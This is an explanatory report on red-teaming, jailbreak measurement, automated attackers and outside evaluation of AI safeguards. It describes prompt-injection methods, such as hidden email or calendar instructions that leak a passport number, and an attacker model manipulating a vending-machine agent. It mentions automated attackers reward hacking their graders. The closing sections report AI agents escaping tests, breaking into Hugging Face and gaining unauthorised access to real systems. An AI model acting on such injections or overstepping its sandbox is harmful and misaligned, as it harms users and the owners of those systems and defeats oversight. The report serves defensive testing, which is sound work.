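A flaw too rare to appear in a test can still occur many times once the product has millions of users. If the retailer's chatbot makes an improper refund in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, but a million real conversations will contain about ten improper refunds.

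The rule of three only puts an upper limit on the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the actual risk, using information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out. Two queries may both fail to get a harmful answer in a single attempt, although one would succeed once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this chance of success the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same query many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

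Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to grow with the number of queries. If p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. They fit a line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

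Suppose, as a made-up example, that the worst of 100 test queries succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. At the same rate, another tenfold increase in queries brings it to 4.1, a success rate of 1.6%, and one more brings it to 2.5, or about 8%. The developer has sent only 1,000 queries and probably seen no harmful answer, but can forecast that 8% rate for the worst query in 100,000.

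To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries about 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a product look safer than it is.

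A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the largest sets in these experiments were far smaller than the billions of queries that a popular model handles. More importantly, the method relies on future queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues excluded attackers who adapt to the model's answers, which is what participants in the demo did all week. The method is better suited to failures that arise in ordinary use, such as a chatbot misleading an honest customer about a refund. For determined attackers, the forecast is best read as an estimate of the risk before they start learning from the model's answers.

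### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic kept testing after the demo. By May 2025 it had a new bug bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which led into a longer-running one. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs that Anthropic put through similar bounties. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Because effort varied, they divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of attempts.

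| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in the original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

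The two-month test looks different in hindsight, given the results in the first row. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the original design during those two months, but they later found four in a newer implementation of it that guarded a newer model. Finding one took, on average, about as long as the average participant in the first test may have spent in total.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production version as having the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the two-stage design in the third row, that chance is nearly one in two, so the bounty results can't distinguish the production version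 from the two-stage design.

For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants therefore had less reason to report partial successes, which may have lowered the count of high-risk vulnerabilities even if the classifiers had not improved.

The production version went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the rate of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as one per 580 hours, which is a weaker bound than the one from the original two-month test. This result doesn't by itself show that the production version is stronger than the original, though other evidence suggests it is, including its better performance against a stored collection of earlier attacks.

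Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage design and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer with only the bounty results would have wrongly concluded that a capable attacker could not find one.

### Hours from experts

UK AISI publishes how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, which measures a safeguard's strength more directly than a period without findings does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the specialists needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system required a new technique and over seven hours of work, about 40 times as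 long. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

A developer's strength in one area does not carry over to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the institute, Davies (2025) put the time needed to find a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and seven hours for an earlier system, but this doesn't mean that safeguards had got weaker, because both the system and the kind of request were different.

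These times are far shorter than the thousands of hours spent in Anthropic's bounties. The systems were different, and the institute's specialists may have had access or tools that bounty participants lacked. Even so, the gap suggests that what an hour of testing finds depends heavily on the tester and their tools. A bound of one success per 1,000 hours applies only to the people who took part, and a specialist with good software may succeed hundreds of times faster.

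Expert time also gives more evidence per hour about the attackers who matter most. If a specialist works for 40 hours without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success per 13 hours. That is a much higher rate than one per 1,000, but the result would still mean the system was probably harder to break than either of the two that the institute compared. The owner can't interpret the bound without knowing who did the testing.

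### When software finds nothing

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, applied the same idea to automated attacks in the summer of 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

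FAR.AI expresses the results as the cost of finding one universal jailbreak: about $58 for Grok, $278 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for the other two. The last figure is a lower bound because the search found no universal jailbreak for those two. It also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The two zeros are much more informative than a zero on its own because the test ran identical attacks on all four models. The same method found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the other two models, so its failure to find any in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reflects a real difference in their safeguards. The retailer could get similar reassurance by planting a known flaw in its test copy and seeing whether the testers find it.

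The results also show how much skill matters on a single system. FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, which produced 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok and 18 in Gemini. Experts guided the other 500, which produced the remaining 385 and 231. Per attack, the expert-guided ones produced about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks in Grok and 26 times as many in Gemini.

The zeros cover only fixed attacks built from published techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report, excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies and describes its standard as deliberately modest. Outsiders had also claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its release. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own product,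 but the dispute shows that two parties can disagree about whether the same outputs count as a finding.

An automatic grader can get this wrong too. In Anthropic's demo, the grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for question four. Anthropic later calculated that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes. FAR.AI's grader made more serious errors. In a preliminary check against human judgements, it missed 21 of 61 successful attacks on biological questions, or 34%. If it missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 66% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have missed some jailbreaks, but argues that the errors don't alter the comparison between models. That is reasonable, since the same grader marks every model. However, a developer who wants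 to rely on a result of zero would need people to reread a sample of the answers that the grader marked as harmless.

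## Continuous automated testing

FAR.AI's results cover four models as they stood in the summer of 2026. Checking whether the next version is as strong requires running the attacks again, and continuous automated testing makes this routine. Software attacks the system after each change or on a schedule, grades the results and alerts a person when a safeguard fails. The simplest tools replay attacks that have worked before, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built automated attackers that search for new ones.

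### From trigger to regression test

The retailer could trigger the cycle whenever someone edits the refund chatbot's code or system prompt, and whenever its supplier announces a model update. It should also test every night, because the supplier may change something without announcing it.

The software then sends each attack in a set to a test copy of the chatbot several times, and a grader marks which attempts succeeded. The grader can be a simple rule, such as a check for any refund above £50 that no employee approved. For harms that are hard to capture in a rule, such as insulting a customer, the grader is usually a language model that reads the conversation. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

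The retailer decides in advance what failure rate it will tolerate, perhaps zero for improper refunds and 2% for rude jokes. When the rate exceeds that limit, the testing system alerts a named employee and, if the flaw is serious, stops the release. The employee checks that the finding is genuine and arranges a fix. The retailer then adds the attack to its regression tests, along with findings from hired testers or a bounty.

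The security company CyCognito can turn attacks that its AI agents have validated into deterministic tests, which need less computing power, according to The Next Web's *CyCognito pushes AI pentesting beyond vulnerability scans as enterprise attack surfaces evolve*. Regression tests for a chatbot still need repeated runs because the chatbot's answers vary.

The test set also needs ordinary requests, since a chatbot that refuses every refund would pass every attack test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) measured how several published defences affect performance on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without any added defence, but 39% with either of two filters meant to catch prompt injections.

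### How many runs each attack needs

If an attack obtains an improper refund in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the flaw 90% of the time. The chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Rarer flaws take many more runs to detect as reliably.

| True success rate | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 20 runs | Missed by 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
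| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 37% |

These figures also apply to retests after a fix. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 5%, a retest of 20 runs has a 36% chance of showing no successes, and the owner may think the flaw is gone.

Small samples also make the measured rate vary by chance. If the true success rate stays at 10%, about one test in eight will record no successes in 20 runs, and about one in eight will record four or more, a measured rate of at least 20%. An employee who saw 0% one night and 20% the next might look for a change in the system when there had been none.

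Running 500 attacks 20 times each takes 10,000 conversations. The retailer could instead run each attack once a night, and after 20 nights it would have the same 88% chance of having caught the 10% flaw. But by then customers could have been exploiting the flaw for almost three weeks. The retailer would do better to run serious attacks many times every night and run the full set only for new releases.

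Published success rates aren't always comparable, because some count successful submissions and others count broken scenarios. In one challenge that Nasr and colleagues set for human attackers, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded. But when they compared people with software, they counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, so the same result can be reported as a 0.3% success rate or as a complete failure of the defence.

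### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

To find new flaws, a program has to propose attacks, score the results and revise the most promising attempts. Scoring is the difficult part because almost every attempt against a strong safeguard fails, and a pass-or-fail score does little to show which attempts to improve.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers found their first successful attacks by hand, but could not keep up with the randomness of the model's answers and the pace of new versions. In an accompanying post, Google DeepMind (2025) called manual searching "slow and inefficient".

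In the tests, Gemini acts as an assistant that can use a person's email or calendar. The person asks for a summary of a message or meeting invitation, which contains hidden instructions to pass on private information, such as a passport number. An attack succeeds only if Gemini issues a working command that would send the correct information to the attacker. A program can check this exactly, without judging whether text is harmful.

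Three automated attackers wrote the hidden instructions:

- **Actor-Critic** uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to issue the harmful command.
- **Beam Search** adds random text to an attack and keeps whatever raises that likelihood.
- **TAP**, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, sees only Gemini's response and scores how closely it matches the command the attacker wants.

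Each of the three attackers developed its attacks on one set of invented conversations, and Shi and colleagues then tested its best attack on 500 others. In every scenario, at least one attacker succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in over 70% of test conversations. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

The team used the successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5. Another program rewrote the attacks into many thousands of variations, and the team paired these with responses in which Gemini ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. The team then fine-tuned the model on these pairs and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

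Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model, but 18% of the time when the team replayed them against Gemini 2.5. The results were much less encouraging when the team let the attackers develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
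| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The average rate fell from 89% to 42%. The two sets of tests covered different tools, so the averages aren't directly comparable with the replay results. Shi and colleagues still conclude that replay alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was.

The training data included attacks through email but not the calendar. TAP's success rate nearly halved for email and hardly changed for the calendar, which suggests that training against this attacker carried over poorly to an unfamiliar tool. But Beam Search failed completely on the calendar, so the pattern may not apply to other attackers.

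In TAP's calendar attack, an instruction not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, reduced the success rate more than the training did. With the instruction, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the newly trained Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues warn that this defence may be overfitted to attacks that need only one extra action, and it could interfere when a user does want to share private information. They tested the models without the additional safeguards in Google's live products, so the rates don't show how often an attack on an ordinary user would succeed.

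Google has kept human testers as well. In an April 2026 post about Gemini in Workspace, its office software, Google describes a continuous search for new attacks that includes specialist human red teams and external programmes.

### OpenAI's attackers, from Atlas to GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar system for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI trained a language model as the attacker, using reinforcement learning to reward it for successful attacks.

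The attacker model can try an attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns a full record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the attack, often several times. This record is much more informative than a pass or fail result. It also gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox caused it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-team campaign or in outside reports.

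OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks by training an updated version of the agent against them, releasing it to all Atlas users and strengthening the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI can also copy attacks it sees criminals using and feed them into the same process. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

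OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the successor to the Atlas attacker, which was trained together with a group of defending models. The training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

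OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real machine and achieved all three goals: it cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, made the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws and was testing new safeguards when it published the results in July 2026.

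The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.3. An early version discovered a class of attacks that worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts.

That last figure is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used to test it. OpenAI tested the model in new environments, which makes simple memorisation less likely, but a different attacker might have found weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. Shi and colleagues, who used the same attack methods to train and test Gemini, acknowledge the same problem. A developer could get a fairer measurement by reserving one automated attacker for testing.

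### Stale attacks and unreliable graders

A fixed set of attacks loses value as developers train on it or on similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. A standard fixed attack failed in every test against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but an automated search succeeded in 75% of them.

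Adaptive attacks don't always work better, though. Shi and colleagues tested their three attackers against eight defences, and in eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than those adapted to the defence. They suspect that some defences give the attacker misleading scores without making the model much safer. A developer therefore needs to run both old and newly adapted attacks.

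An automated attacker can also exploit its grader, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker earned high scores by exploiting a known habit of language models, so its scores did not measure the strength of the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Automatic grading also sometimes failed in their human competition, where human judges settled the appeals.

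Even small grading errors matter when software runs thousands of tests. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, a nightly test with 10,000 of them will produce about 100 false alarms. Missing successful attacks makes flaws look rarer than they are. If a grader misses about a third of successes, as FAR.AI's did for biology in a preliminary check, an attack that works 10% of the time appears to work 6.6% of the time. The chance that the grader records no success in 20 runs then rises from 12% to about 26%.

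Grading is even harder in specialist fields, as Microsoft's red team found. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which describes another attacker trained to find new attacks, lists grading among its limitations. Language models and automatic detectors graded the attacks. Human grading would have been better, but judging some of the harms required specialist knowledge.

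### People against software

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition and their automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The fixed attack succeeded in none of them, the automated search in 69%, and the human participants, taken together, in all 29.

The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. If each run had the same 69% chance of success and runs were independent, two runs in total would break 90% of scenarios and three would break 97%. Real runs would probably keep failing on the same difficult scenarios, so the improvement would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help significantly.

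Individual testers' results were much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The results support using a large and varied group of people, but they don't show that a typical tester is better than software.

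Nine months later, OpenAI reported the opposite result. GPT-Red and human red teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public prompt injection competition, using scenarios GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

GPT-Red was a far more powerful attacker than the search in the earlier study, and had probably learned a lot in training about how OpenAI's models behave. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product and doesn't say how many people took part, how long they worked or how many attempts they made. The result is still strong evidence that a specially trained attacker can outperform people on prompt injection with clearly defined goals. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks for dangerous scientific knowledge, where it is hard to decide what counts as success.

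The researchers set the goals in both comparisons, so neither measures how well people and software choose what to attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which compares the instructions given to software and to people, classifies automated methods partly by how their designers direct them towards harms. If the designers of the retailer's testing software think only about refunds, the software may attack the chatbot all year without checking whether the chatbot reveals another customer's address. A person might notice such a leak while testing something else.

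### Can it replace a periodic red team?

Some sellers say that continuous automated testing can replace human red teams. FireCompass' *Continuous Automated Red Teaming* states that the company's type of product "replaces the red team engagement", and contrasts weekly or on-demand tests with a yearly manual exercise. FireCompass is describing conventional IT systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Red Teaming Your AI Before Attackers Do* makes a related claim about AI, that human red teams can't deal with its randomness and cost too much to use continuously.

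Other sellers disagree. In TechInformed's *NetSPI launches continuous pentesting for cloud and external attack surfaces*, an executive at the testing company NetSPI says "automation only isn't enough". All three companies have products to sell, so their statements are weak evidence either way.

Repeating thousands of attacks by hand would be impractical, as Palo Alto Networks says, but human testers can use software for the repetition. Microsoft's red team did this when it sent each image prompt 50 times. Randomness is therefore a reason to give experts better tools, but doesn't by itself justify replacing them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise finds that recent research favours combining automation with human oversight.

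Automated testing can replace the part of an engagement that repeats known attacks. It will usually do that part better because it can test every version enough times to measure a success rate. For prompt injection, the best automated attackers may now also replace much of the search for new attacks. But OpenAI keeps one such attacker, GPT-Red, for internal use, and a product that replays a fixed list of attacks is far less capable. Even with GPT-Red, OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red teaming.

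Experts still have to decide which harms matter, judge answers in specialist fields and check the grader. A company can bring in outside experts for short engagements or give them lasting access.

The retailer can test a seller's claim that an automated tool can replace its red team before cancelling the next engagement. It could run the tool on the version of the chatbot that its last red team attacked, without showing the seller the team's report. If the tool misses the most serious findings, it isn't a replacement. If it finds them all, the retailer should still try it on a newly added feature, where neither the seller nor the tool has a list of old flaws to work from.

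## Outside testers with lasting access, and what the rules require

An outside expert who returns to the same system for months learns how the safeguards fit together, can attack each fix soon after the developer makes it, and can compare successive versions. A team on a 15-day contract has to learn the system first and may leave before the developer has fixed anything.

The retailer could hire a specialist for two days a month for a year instead of 24 days in a row. By her sixth visit, she would know which of her old attacks had nearly worked after the last fix, and could start with whatever had changed since. No new version of the chatbot would go untested for much more than a month.

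The most detailed public accounts of this kind of testing come from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 September 2025 both described their voluntary work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies were writing about their own products, and UK AISI added only a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, in which it credits them with giving it the deep access it needed.

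### What the government institutes found

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how consultations with the two institutes grew into an ongoing partnership. Both attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic kept giving them newer versions afterwards.

The testers had far more access than an ordinary user. Anthropic gave them models ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It also shared the design of the safeguards, the flaws it knew about and its detailed rules on forbidden requests. The testers could see the classifiers' scores too, which helped them refine failed attempts.

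The institutes found flaws before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some flaws individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws they found or how long any repair took.

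OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In the longer one, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would test it again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

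OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for it. It also switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack other safeguards separately, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. As a result, the institute found some failures that a real attacker would have struggled to reach.

According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end, getting past all of them with a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the attack was ready. It takes at least two tests to show whether repairs have made a system harder to break, since one test measures only how hard it is at the time. UK AISI's testers were also learning more about the system, which should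 have made their attacks easier, so the increase in difficulty is more convincing than if a new team had reported it.

In the other project, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that neither could be exploited, but further analysis led to an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

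That is how long the repair took, which can be much less than how long the flaws were exposed. CAISI was testing a product that customers already used, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaws had been there. The problem was also partly in conventional software, where a complete fix is often possible. OpenAI gives no repair times for UK AISI's reports, some of which required further training of its classifiers.

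Both developers favour lasting relationships with testers. Anthropic says sustained work lets testers find more complex flaws, and OpenAI says it can be more valuable than a single test before release. But neither compared sustained work with a single test using the same number of hours. The institutes also had very good access, which may explain their results just as well as the length of the work does. CAISI's change of mind is the clearest argument for more time, because a team that stopped after the first analysis would have reported the two flaws as harmless.

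### What lasting access costs

Outside testers can lose access that depends on the developer's goodwill, as UK AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to eWeek, only selected US organisations could use the model when it came out. Without access to it, the institute could make little use of what it knew about earlier versions.

Dependence can also affect what testers publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the developers' cooperation to test their next models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the power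 dynamic between evaluators and AI companies "lopsided".

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how a developer and an evaluator can each have information to protect, and how their needs can conflict. A developer wants to protect its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because training them can cost tens of millions of dollars. An evaluator may want to hide its test questions, because a developer that has seen them could train the model to pass.

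Evaluators who hold a developer's secrets also become targets. METR (2026) restricts most logins to approved devices and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Even so, METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

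Familiarity can make testers less inventive. The retailer's specialist may stop trying simple attacks that failed in January, although a model update in June could have made them work. Regression tests would catch those attacks, but not ones she has never thought of. A more varied group might think of them. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants together did better than the best individual. Banking has a similar problem, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have rotating examiners. An AI developer could also replace part of its outside team each year, but would then need time to train the newcomers.

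Few people can do this work, and the same organisations appear repeatedly. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. One of its employees also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, so one or two people can achieve a lot, though they can only work at one company at a time.

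These three-week exercises were fixed-term tests within a longer relationship. This arrangement suits a company that wants concentrated attack time from people who already know it. It also makes it easier to bring in someone new for a single exercise, as happened with the Redwood employee in OpenAI's exercise.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

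Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had left a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The inquiry that followed showed how little outsiders can do in a short visit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave the three investigators two days on site at first, and eventually six. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

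Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

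METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which the company announced on 15 October, comes closer to the original promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes six METR employees with company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, so these terms look like a concession.

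Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that other METR staff can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR can answer part of this objection by stating what it didn't have time to examine.

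OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and the four organisations announced. The table compares these terms with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
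| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | More limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers that run only; a second assessment was still under discussion |
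| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI's assessors can get valuable material, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the company's list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But they have much less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk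 to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes. Readers may therefore be unable to check Apollo's conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

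Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

As thezvi argues, the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are fixed-term engagements. They still give outside testers far more time than the week or so they have often had before a release. Transluce's planned second visit would be a step towards lasting access.

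Most of the embedded work at both companies is about whether models misbehave and whether the developer would notice. It does little to show whether an outsider could jailbreak the safeguards against misuse, so a developer with embedded evaluators still needs a red team to test that.

### Keeping tests contained

Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. If the model is an agent that can use software and reach a network, a set-up mistake can turn the test into a real attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and used it to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI (2026)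 disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had also seen models go beyond the limits of a test.

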